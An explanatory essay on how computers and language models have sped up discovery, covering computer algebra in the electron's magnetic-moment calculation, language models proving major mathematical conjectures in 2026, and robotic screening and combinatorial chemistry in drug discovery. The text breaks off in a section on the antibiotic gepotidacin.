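In CERN Courier's *The most important tool you've never heard of* (2026), Thomas Gehrmann of the University of Zurich says that physicists did most cutting-edge calculations with the computer algebra system FORM, and that others could often repeat them in Mathematica or Maple a few years later, once computers had improved. Vermaseren's *New features of FORM* puts the advantage at more than five years of hardware progress. Both men use FORM and have a stake in it, but their estimates are at least plausible, and they suggest that it brought the hardest calculations forward by several years. Gehrmann's main example is a calculation from the early 2000s by Vermaseren, Sven Moch and Andreas Vogt of how the mix of quarks and gluons inside a proton changes with energy, which he calls crucial for the whole programme at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

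### The electron's magnetic moment

An electron behaves like a tiny magnet, and physicists have been calculating its strength, g, since 1947. The history of that calculation shows what machines added at each stage. Dirac's equation predicts that g is exactly 2, but the real value is about 0.1% larger. Physicists call a = (g − 2)/2 the anomaly. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, expresses the anomaly as a series in powers of α/π (about 0.0023), where α measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Each higher power requires Feynman diagrams with one more loop.

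*Lepton anomalous magnetic moments* (Wittig, 2025) is the source for the diagram counts and contribution sizes below, and *From Euler's play with infinite series to the anomalous magnetic moment* (Todorov, 2018) is the source for most of the earlier dates.

| Loops | Diagrams | Who completed it, and when | Contribution to a, in trillionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Schwinger, 1947 | 1,161,409,732 |
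| 2 | 7 | Petermann and Sommerfield, 1957 | −1,772,302 |
| 3 | 72 | Kinoshita, 1995 (numerically); Laporta and Remiddi, 1996 (exactly) | 14,804 |
| 4 | 891 | Kinoshita's group over several decades (numerically); Laporta, 2017 (to 1,100 digits) | −55.6 |
| 5 | 12,672 | Kinoshita's group, 2012, revised 2024 (numerically) | 0.4 |
| 6 | About 120,000 | Nobody yet | Not calculated |

Julian Schwinger's single diagram gave α/2π, which matched the measurements of the time and helped to establish the theory. None of the later results in the table contributed as much to physics.

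In 1950, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll published a two-loop result that involved only seven diagrams, but it contained errors that nobody found until a measurement in 1956 disagreed with it. André Petermann and Charles Sommerfield then separately got the right answer. Decades later, Kroll said the errors were "arithmetic".

By 1971 a new kind of experiment was 1,400 times more precise than the 1956 measurement, so theorists needed the 72 three-loop diagrams. Todorov quotes an account in which this work, begun in the 1960s, gave a major push to computer algebra. Calculating some of the diagrams exactly still took thirty years. *High-precision calculation of the 4-loop contribution* (2017) reports that the four-loop diagrams took Laporta another twenty years. He reduced all 891 to 334 master integrals. In *High-precision four-loop mass and wave function renormalization in QED* (2020), he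 used these integrals to calculate other properties of the electron to the same precision.

At five loops, people could no longer write the programs by hand. Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues describe their method for the hardest 6,354 diagrams in *Automated Calculation Scheme for alpha^n Contributions of QED to Lepton g-2*. They used an identity from the theory and a symmetry under reversing time to reduce these to 389 integrals. For each integral, their software started from a one-line description, used FORM and Maple for the algebra, and in 10 to 20 minutes produced about 80,000 lines of code that estimates the integral by random sampling. At that size, the 389 programs come to about 31 million lines.

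The computers' results needed checking as much as Karplus and Kroll's had. Sergey Volkov calculated the same set of diagrams independently, and his total differed from the earlier one by about five standard deviations. Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment*, compared the two calculations diagram by diagram and found no clear discrepancy in any single diagram. But the small differences in 98 of the integrals tended to go the same way. The group recalculated those 98 with far more samples, and the discrepancy disappeared.

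Computers made the comparison between theory and experiment for the electron's anomalous magnetic moment one of the most exact in science. In the values Laporta gave in 2017, the two differ by less than one part in a billion. If physicists had stopped at two loops, their prediction would now be wrong by about 14,700 trillionths, more than 100,000 times the uncertainty of the best measurement.

The result was a very stringent test of a theory that physicists already accepted, and it has not revealed any new physics. More algebra would not help much at the moment, because the prediction depends on the value of α, which experimenters still have to settle. The two best measurements, one with rubidium atoms and one with caesium, disagree by 5.5 standard deviations. Switching from one to the other moves the prediction by about 1.4 trillionths, more than three times the five-loop contribution.

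### Identities, digits of pi and simple groups

In pure mathematics, Herbert Wilf and Doron Zeilberger made a large class of identities almost as routine as multiplying out brackets. Combinatorics is full of sums such as C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,n) = 2ⁿ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Mathematicians used to look for a separate argument for each one. In the method that Wilf and Zeilberger published in 1990, the first step is to divide every term by the right-hand side, so that the claim becomes "these terms add up to 1". Call the terms F(n,k). The computer then looks for a second function G with

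F(n + 1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k).

When this equation is summed over all k, the right side cancels in pairs to zero, so the total is the same for n + 1 as for n. It is then enough to check that the total equals 1 when n = 0. In the example, F(n,k) is C(n,k)/2ⁿ, and G(n,k) = −C(n,k−1)/2ⁿ⁺¹ works. An algorithm Bill Gosper published in 1978 finds G or shows that none of the required form exists.

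Wilf and Zeilberger's method proves identities that people supply. The American Mathematical Society gave them a Steele Prize for it in 1998, and mathematicians admired the method much more than the individual proofs it produced. Mathematicians tend to value a type of theorem less once its proofs can be automated. Colton mentions that in 1321 Levi ben Gerson took a page and a half to prove that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b².

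Computers can also suggest formulas that nobody has thought of. PSLQ, an algorithm by Helaman Ferguson and David Bailey, takes several numbers to high precision and looks for whole-number multiples of them that add up to zero. Given 0.785398…, 0.463648… and 0.321751…, which are π/4, arctan ½ and arctan ⅓, it would return 1, −1 and −1, because the first is the sum of the other two. The more numbers it is given, the more digits it needs to avoid reporting coincidences. Laporta needed extreme precision partly because he used PSLQ to turn his decimals into exact formulas. The hardest cases involved about 500 candidate numbers, each calculated to 9,600 digits.

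In 1995 Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe wanted to calculate distant digits of pi without calculating the earlier ones. They knew that a certain kind of series makes this possible for the logarithm of 2, so they looked for a similar series for pi, and the search found

π = Σ 16⁻ᵏ · [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)],

summed over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first two terms already give 3.1414. The formula gives digits in base 16, and its proof takes only ordinary calculus. It surprised specialists and became famous, but it did not solve a long-open problem, so it falls short of a frontier breakthrough.

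Computers contributed to a much bigger result in group theory, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are of whole numbers. The proof takes up thousands of pages and shows that they all belong to a few infinite families, except for 26 "sporadic" groups. Mathematicians often worked out the size and many properties of a sporadic group before they knew whether it existed. Richard Lyons did this for a group with about 5 × 10¹⁶ elements, and in 1973 Charles Sims used a computer to construct it as a set of rearrangements of 8,835,156 points. In 1977 Sims and Jeffrey Leon did the same for the Baby Monster, which Bernd Fischer had predicted, with more than 13 billion points.

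The Baby Monster is also a rare case that shows roughly when a result would have come without the computer. In 1980 Robert Griess constructed the Monster, the largest sporadic group, by hand. The Monster contains a close relative of the Baby Monster, so his work also proved, without computers, that the Baby Monster exists. The computer had brought that result forward by about three years.

### Wide use, but no measure of speed

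Beeson wrote in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* (around 2003) that computers had found the first proofs of fewer than 100 theorems. By then, physicists were publishing a paper every few days that cited the computer algebra program FORM.

The difference comes largely from what people ask each tool to do. A prover has to finish a whole proof to be useful, whereas an algebra system can help with one tedious step in a project that somebody else has planned. Colton, for instance, studied the graph that joins two divisors of a number whenever one divides the other, and wanted to know for which numbers it can be drawn on paper with no lines crossing. He had Maple test the numbers from 1 to 100, saw where the failures began, and could then state and prove the general rule. Gehrmann says that in groups doing many-loop calculations, a new student's first task is usually to learn FORM.

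FORM's future is uncertain despite its wide use. Quanta Magazine reported in 2022 that maintaining it depended mostly on Vermaseren, then 73, because universities reward papers, not tools. The magazine predicted that younger physicists would switch to programs that are easier to use but orders of magnitude slower, and would give up on some problems. Davies, Kaneko and colleagues have since released a major update that can generate Feynman diagrams itself (*FORM Version 5.0*, 2026), and other researchers are training language models to write FORM code (*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, 2026). But Joshua Davies told CERN Courier that the program's future still "isn't secure".

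None of these accounts measures whether computer algebra made discoveries come sooner. Todorov, Wittig and Colton record what people calculated or proved, but don't compare it with what would have happened without the software. That comparison would be hard to make because the programs spread through whole fields at once. The best available evidence is the three years for the Baby Monster and the roughly five-year lead that Vermaseren claimed for FORM over its rivals. In both cases, people already knew exactly what they wanted to calculate and were held up by the calculation itself. There is much less evidence of a gain where people were held up by the lack of an idea.

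The dates in the magnetic-moment table are a poor guide to the effect of computer algebra. After the two-loop result of 1957, exact or nearly exact results took another 39 years for three loops and 21 more for four. The field appears to have slowed down after it got computers, but without them it would probably have stopped at the seven diagrams of the two-loop calculation.

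## Why did language models solve open problems that earlier provers could not?

In 2024 Avigad judged that automated reasoning had had almost no impact on mathematics, and that remained true for about two more years. Between May and December 2026, language models disproved the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, settled the invariant subspace problem, and did much of the work in proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Faster computers explain little of the difference. Older provers tried nearly every inference their rules allowed, except those they could discard for their length or form. Language models have learned from a huge body of existing mathematics which steps tend to work, so they can propose a few promising ones for a proof assistant, a calculation or a person to check.

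### Suggesting steps instead of trying them all

For every whole number n there is a larger prime. The usual proof takes the smallest prime factor p of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If p were no larger than n, it would divide n!. Since it also divides n! + 1, it would have to divide 1, which is impossible, so p is larger than n. Every step is routine except choosing n! + 1. An older prover could reach that expression only by working through n + 1, n · n, (n + 1) · n and all the others of similar length. A language model produces it at once because the trick appears in thousands of texts.

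A language model has no existing proof of an open problem to copy, but its training still helps it guess what kind of step suits a given goal. Even modest narrowing at each step greatly reduces the search. If a proof has twenty steps, cutting the options at each from ten to two reduces the number of possible sequences from 10²⁰ to about a million.

*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, by the philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024), describes an early success of this kind, Google DeepMind's FunSearch system. It worked on cap sets, which can be explained with the card game SET. Each card has four features with three possible values each, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three, and a cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can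 be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards and more than 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible collections.

FunSearch searched through short programs that rank the cards. A fixed procedure went through the cards in ranked order, kept each card that did not complete a set with two already kept, and scored the program by the number of cards kept. FunSearch showed a language model two high-scoring programs, asked for a third, and added it to the pool if it scored well. After about 2.5 million rounds it found a cap set of 512 cards, beating the previous record of 496. For a related construction, DeepMind's researchers could not get the same result by changing programs at random, with a SAT solver, or with a different language model. The model's suggestions evidently mattered, though nobody has explained why they were good.

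AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* the following year, applied the idea to whole proofs in Lean. It works like this:

1. Somebody writes the problem as a statement in Lean, which becomes the goal.
2. A neural network reads the goal, suggests several tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof will need.
3. Lean runs each tactic. It rejects the invalid ones and, for the others, returns whatever is still left to prove.
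4. The program continues from the most promising positions, much as a chess program does, until nothing is left to prove.

AlphaProof learned from its own successful proofs, which provers such as EQP could not do. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements, and every proof that Lean accepted became training material. For the hardest problems, it also spent days practising on variants of each one. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. With a separate program for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. It took up to three days on problems that contestants had a few hours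 to solve, and people had translated the problems into Lean beforehand.

AlphaProof had to be right at every step. By August 2026 Anthropic was using a general model, a research version of Claude, that reasoned in ordinary mathematical language and left the formal proof until the end. Asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, it proposed 650 ideas in the first session, all of which failed. In the second it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which downloaded 54 papers and wrote hundreds of small programs to test their guesses. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new result about the proportion of cases in which the hypothesis holds. It wrote a paper on the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, went through the argument, while Claude and another staff member turned it into a Lean proof.

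### The argument that finding proofs will stay hard

Dean and Naibo argued in 2024 that artificial intelligence would not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs. They start from the problem of deciding, for any given statement, whether it follows from the axioms of mathematics, and they take the difficulty of this problem to be a good measure of how hard it is to settle open questions. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can solve this problem for every statement if the axioms are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.

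Weaker systems are little easier to automate. A program can correctly decide every statement that involves only the addition of whole numbers, and Martin Davis ran one in 1954. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such program needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of length n, where c is a fixed constant. If c were 0.1, some statements of 100 symbols would take more than 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits. Dean and Naibo concluded that finding proofs is hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for people.

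Dean and Naibo themselves raised the obvious objection that mathematicians want answers to particular questions, and that a problem that is hard in general can have easy cases. Testing whether a large number is prime, for example, is easier if the number is one less than a power of two. They agreed that the questions mathematicians choose might be easier or harder than average, and looked at the evidence.

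A comparison of the Robbins problem, the Pythagorean triples problem and the cap sets found that the three successes had two features in common. The machines used brute force, generating and testing more candidates than anyone could survey. Each result was also a statement that an object with a certain property exists, so finding one such object settles it. Many famous problems instead concern whether every number has a certain property. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is one, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to another. Checking numbers one at a time could refute such a conjecture but never prove it.

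Dean and Naibo pointed out that "There is a proof of Goldbach's conjecture" is itself a claim that some object exists, so a search through proofs could in principle succeed. They thought the day when computers settled a famous problem this way, if it ever came, "may still be a long way off".

### What the models solved in 2026

| Result | Month | Kind | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture is false | May | Construction | Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof |
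| Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | July | Counterexample, a short formula | Direct calculation, then Lean and Isabelle |
| OpenAI's 377 results | October | Various | Lean, for those with formal proofs |
| Riemann hypothesis is true | November | Proof that draws on a large body of theory | Lean, with several independent checkers |
| Invariant subspace problem: the answer is no | December | Counterexample, an infinite object | Anthropic's researchers, then Lean with three checkers |

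The Jacobian result fits Dean and Naibo's expectations best. The conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map's Jacobian, a determinant built from its derivatives, is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, explains that a nonzero Jacobian means the map can be undone near any point. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the original everywhere. In the example, the map that does this sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

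On 20 July Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with Anthropic's model Fable 5. His casual post supplied the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question. Any computer algebra system can check such a map by computing nine derivatives and one determinant, then confirming that the map sends two given points to the same place. Ramos and his colleagues checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle, and others had Lean versions the same day. The claim had the simple logical form that Dean and Naibo expected, but Tao noted that brute force would be very unlikely to find the example, even though it is extremely quick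 to verify.

The unit distance conjecture is harder to refute because no single example is enough. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point pairs with its neighbours, which gives about 2n pairs. With spacing one fifth, points three steps across and four steps up are also one unit apart, because 3² + 4² = 5², and the count rises to about 6n. Finer grids do better still, but the number of pairs per point grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero the count stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. Disproving this requires arrangements for larger and larger n and a proof that they all beat the bound for the same δ. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI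 model did this.

The invariant subspace problem also needed a proof, not just an example. An operator here is a rule that moves the points of a space and respects addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every operator maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics, maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Anthropic's counterexample of 2 December is an infinite object, so nobody can confirm it by plugging in numbers. It needs a proof that the operator maps no such subspace into itself. An unreleased Claude model produced that proof, which takes five pages, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

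### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula estimates about 78,628, an error of 130. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 here. In August, after Anthropic's result on the same subject, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. In October an AI system proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had understood the argument. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he and Claude had found together.

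*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the central idea. Mathematicians had long ago proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for equations in finite number systems, and Sergei Stepanov had found an especially simple proof. Stepanov builds a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution of the equation. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it has an m-fold zero at each of N solutions, N is at most d/m. He differentiates the polynomial to show that a zero is repeated. The ordinary hypothesis concerns whole numbers, which nobody knew how to differentiate.

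Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the real problem. Claude then proposed using a long chain of "theta lifts" in place of repeated zeros. Theta lifts are operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

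The proof also depended on earlier machine results. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result about Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced on 6 October, the day of its bulk release, and ends on 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, in which he contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

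Dean and Naibo relied on theorems showing that no program can decide every mathematical statement, and those theorems still hold. Their weak premise was that the difficulty of deciding every statement measures the difficulty of the questions people care about. Mathematicians tend to ask questions that connect with existing theory, and a model trained on that theory is well placed to suggest which parts of it to use. Dean and Naibo also wrote that people usually solve famous problems by following analogies, borrowing methods from apparently unrelated fields and inventing abstract theories. The Riemann proof follows an analogy, and the theta lifts come from a different part of number theory than Stepanov's method.

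Dean and Naibo used "brute force" for searches that ignore the mathematical content and go through more candidates than anyone could survey. One could still call Claude's approach generating and testing, since all 650 ideas in its first session in August failed, but a patient reader could get through them in a few weeks.

### More results and more major ones

Both the number of results and the number of major breakthroughs rose in 2026. OpenAI alone released 377 results in October. Mathematicians had listed the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, among the most important in their subject long before anyone could have chosen them to suit a machine. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan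 Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the day of the Riemann announcement.

It matters that the problems were chosen in advance, because a list of successes leaves out the problems on which models failed. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that until November it was reasonable to ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named beforehand as a test.

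The proof also fairly clearly came sooner than it would have without language models. The hypothesis had been open since 1859, and the only other recent candidate for a proof was a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which by his own account was far from ready. Just before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the hypothesis would be resolved in about 2035, and as recently as July its estimate was in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters do not keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a somewhat earlier date. But they presumably also allowed for some help from AI, and would have given a later date for mathematicians working without it.

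Breakthroughs per unit of effort are harder to judge because we would have to count the computing and staff time behind these results. It is also too early to rank most of the 377 results. At least one line of work from OpenAI's October announcements contributed to a major proof within six weeks, so some of the extra volume was useful.

### Checking, understanding and choosing

Formally verifying a proof used to take years. Hales announced a proof in 1998, and his team didn't finish verifying it until 2014. In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

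Mathematicians normally take months to check a major proof, according to Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Checking the Riemann proof took a day, although the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean and Alpöge had released no readable version. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the raw proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

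Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. This mattered for the invariant subspace problem, which is open for Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians already had counterexamples in a broader class, Banach spaces. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) unfolded every definition and confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces. Such an audit takes days, so checking is no longer the main obstacle for results that come with a formal proof.

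Understanding the proof takes much longer. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has promoted Lean for years, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). The original proof would have filled more than 250,000 pages if written out. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, describes how volunteers trying to shorten it cut the code by about a fifth, to 13.7 million lines. On 25 November, Anthropic released a version made with Claude that had only 478,000 lines. People merged more than 2,000 further changes over the next two days, but the length hardly changed. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck and needs a new idea. The four-colour theorem is a discouraging precedent, since it still has no illuminating proof after fifty years. But the Riemann proof uses theory that number theorists already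 know, so they have more to work with. They are also interested in it. When the Cambridge mathematician Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof, the audience barely fitted in the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

In a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians over the summer, Tao had argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and simplifying proofs. So far the race to be first has sped up. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that mathematicians were using Lean to time-stamp their theorems before writing them up in a form anyone could follow. Dehaye had worked on related mathematics about fifteen years earlier, and on 24 November he and his AI agents started on a shorter version of the Riemann proof. Anthropic's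 version appeared the next day. Dehaye's first reaction was to publish everything he had at once, to establish that he had done the work.

People still choose much of what the models work on. Mathew prompted the Jacobian question, Alpöge picked the setting for the Riemann argument, and Erdős and others left long lists of problems. Models may take over some of this choice, since Claude's August result was an unintended by-product of a request to prove something else. The old lists will eventually run short, and mathematicians who cannot follow the recent proofs will find it harder to pose good new questions.

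## What did robotic screening and combinatorial chemistry do for new drugs?

A compound that works in a plastic dish is still only a candidate drug, whereas a proof is finished once a computer has checked it. In the 1990s drug companies began using robots to test compounds by the hundred thousand. This greatly increased the number of tests, but researchers still disagree about how many important drugs resulted.

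### From assay to lead

A screening campaign usually starts with a target, the molecule the drug should act on. Most targets are proteins. If a company wants to block an enzyme that bacteria need, biologists can design an assay in which the working enzyme makes a solution glow and blocking the enzyme dims the light. Robots fill plastic plates with 384 or 1,536 small wells, add a different compound to each test well and measure the glow. If 32 wells on a 384-well plate hold controls, the plate tests 352 compounds, and a collection of 500,000 takes about 1,420 plates.

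The controls show whether the assay can tell a working enzyme from a blocked one. Some contain no compound, and others contain a known blocker. In 1999 Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg proposed a measure of assay quality, Z′, that became standard:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₁ + σ₂) / |μ₁ − μ₂|

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average readings of the two kinds of control, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. Suppose the working enzyme gives an average reading of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the blocked enzyme gives 20 with a standard deviation of 3. Then Z′ is 1 − 24/80, or 0.7. Nearly all readings fall within three standard deviations of their average, so 0.7 means that 70% of the gap between the two averages is free of noise. If the standard deviations were 12 and 8, Z′ would drop to 0.25. Laboratories usually want at least 0.5. A high Z′ shows that the assay is reliable, but not that blocking the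 enzyme would treat a disease.

Compounds that give a reproducible signal are called hits, and a screen can produce many of them. *Lessons Learnt from Assembling Screening Libraries for Drug Discovery for Neglected Diseases* describes a library of 57,438 compounds built for laboratories with small budgets. In its first screen, 1.3% of the compounds cut the target's activity by more than half.

Many first-round hits are false because so few compounds are active. Suppose 100 of 500,000 compounds really block the enzyme, and the assay catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The laboratory then has about 2,580 apparent hits, of which 97% are false. In real screens, artefacts can make up as much as 80–100% of initial hits when laboratories omit the proper controls, according to a journal editorial quoted in Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *Hit Identification*. Some of the compounds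 behind these false hits react with almost any protein, some clump into particles that trap the enzyme, and some interfere with the light the assay measures.

Chemists therefore repeat the test, then run it at several concentrations, since a real blocker should have more effect at higher doses. They also use a different kind of assay to rule out compounds that were false positives in the first one, and they test close chemical relatives of the hit. If small changes to the molecule raise or lower its effect in a consistent pattern, the effect is probably real. A hit that passes these tests, and that chemists can modify and patent, may become a lead, a compound good enough to develop further.

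After screening finds a hit, the work slows down. Robots can screen millions of compounds in a few months, but according to *On drug discovery against infectious diseases and academic medicinal chemistry contributions*, chemists may need months to make a handful of variants of one hit when the chemistry is difficult, and a project may need thousands of variants. The final compound often looks quite unlike the hit. More than half of the 156 drug candidates that Cambridge MedChem Consulting discusses were structurally very different from their starting points.

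*The repurposing of Tebipenem pivoxil as alternative therapy for severe gastrointestinal infections* describes a recent search for drugs against *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Researchers tested about 1.7 million compounds from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) on live bacteria, along with several thousand compounds already known to kill bacteria. They retested the hits, kept those that worked at low concentrations, and tried them on strains from Vietnamese patients. That left 2,269 compounds in seven classes. The researchers ended up proposing tebipenem, an existing antibiotic, as the treatment.

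### A million compounds from 300 reactions

Screening on this scale created a demand for compounds that chemists could not meet by making them one at a time. Combinatorial chemistry met that demand, especially through split-and-pool synthesis. A chemist divides a batch of tiny plastic beads among several vessels and attaches a different building block to the beads in each. The chemist then mixes all the beads, divides them again, and attaches a different second block in each vessel. Each bead goes into only one vessel per round, so it ends up carrying many copies of a single compound.

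With three building blocks, A, B and C, two rounds take six reactions and give nine compounds, from AA to CC. With b building blocks, k rounds give bᵏ compounds from only b × k reactions. A hundred blocks and three rounds give a million compounds from 300 reactions, and a fourth round gives 100 million from 400. The beads are distributed at random, so the chemist needs more beads than compounds. With a million beads for a million compounds, about 37% of the compounds would be missing, and with three million beads, about 5%.

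Industry analysts later estimated that the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. But a million compounds made this way are all similar, because they share the same overall plan and the same hundred parts. Estimates of the number of possible drug-like molecules run as high as 10³⁰, so even a billion compounds would be a tiny sample. *The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* notes that "you will only find what you screen", so success depends on whether the sample comes from a useful region.

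### Seventy screens for new antibiotics

GSK's search for antibiotics is the best-documented test of robotic screening. Nearly all existing antibiotics attack a few targets, and bacteria were becoming resistant to them. In 1995 scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium, which let companies search every gene for new targets. GSK and the firms that merged to form it spent seven years on this search, which the company described in *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007).

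Hopkins, Bickerton and colleagues (2011) summarise the results in *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases*. "Essential" genes here are those that bacteria cannot live without.

| Stage, 1995–2001 | Number |
|---|---|
| Genes evaluated | Over 300 |
| Essential genes | 160 |
| Screens, each of 260,000–530,000 compounds | 70 |
| Screens that gave hits | 16 |
| Screens that gave a lead | 5 |
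| Leads that GSK was still working on by the 2007 report | 1 |

In total, the robots ran between 18 and 37 million tests. Two of the five leads blocked enzymes that make fatty acids, two blocked enzymes that prepare amino acids for building proteins, and one blocked an enzyme that trims newly made proteins.

Pfizer did no better than GSK, according to a comparison by Patrick Vallance, then GSK's head of research, in *Addressing the challenges of antibacterial discovery and development* (2014). Pfizer ran 62 screens, some on isolated enzymes and some on whole bacteria, and got four leads. Across all diseases, about 80% of the industry's screens produce a lead. At that rate, Pfizer's and GSK's 132 screens would have given about 106 leads instead of nine. AMR.Solutions' *Antibacterial discovery is hard really really hard* (2024) lists AstraZeneca's published review of its 65 antibacterial screens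 beside GSK's review.

Vallance's 80% also shows that antibiotics are a poor guide to screening in general, because they were an unusually hard case. There were at least two reasons for this, one of which was the compounds being screened. *Antibacterial Discovery* calls it a "fatal assumption" that company libraries contained anything like an antibiotic. Natural antibiotics tend to be large and complex, whereas the libraries were full of smaller, greasier molecules that could not get into the bacteria, so a compound could block an isolated enzyme very well and still leave the living cell unharmed.

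The choice of targets was the other reason. Hopkins and colleagues estimate that only about 15% of an organism's proteins can bind a drug-like compound, and that about 19% of genes are essential. If the two properties are unrelated, less than 3% of proteins have both, or about 114 in a bacterium with 4,000 genes. A useful antibiotic must also work on many species. Testing for essential genes by deleting them one at a time would also reject some targets that medicine has relied on for decades. Penicillin and its relatives work by blocking at least two related proteins at once, and bacteria can lose some of these proteins one at a time without harm.

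After 2002, GSK put less effort into untried targets and more into new chemical structures for targets that existing antibiotics had already shown to be vulnerable. One result was retapamulin, a skin ointment derived from a natural antibiotic, which US regulators approved in 2007. By 2014 Vallance wanted a much broader search, including antibodies, viruses that infect bacteria, and drugs that act on the patient's own proteins.

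*Integrating bacterial molecular genetics with chemical biology for renewed antibacterial drug discovery*, a 2024 review, finds that two decades of screening against isolated bacterial targets produced no clinical candidates, and describes a return to testing compounds on whole bacteria. *High-Throughput Screening of Natural Product and Synthetic Molecule Libraries*, a review that still recommends screening, compares the search for a new antibiotic to looking for a needle in a haystack.

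### Does gepotidacin come from those screens?

In March 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved gepotidacin, a GSK antibiotic with a new mechanism, for urinary tract infections. In 1998, in the middle of its genomic campaign, GSK started the programme that led to the drug, so it might look like a late success for the seventy screens.

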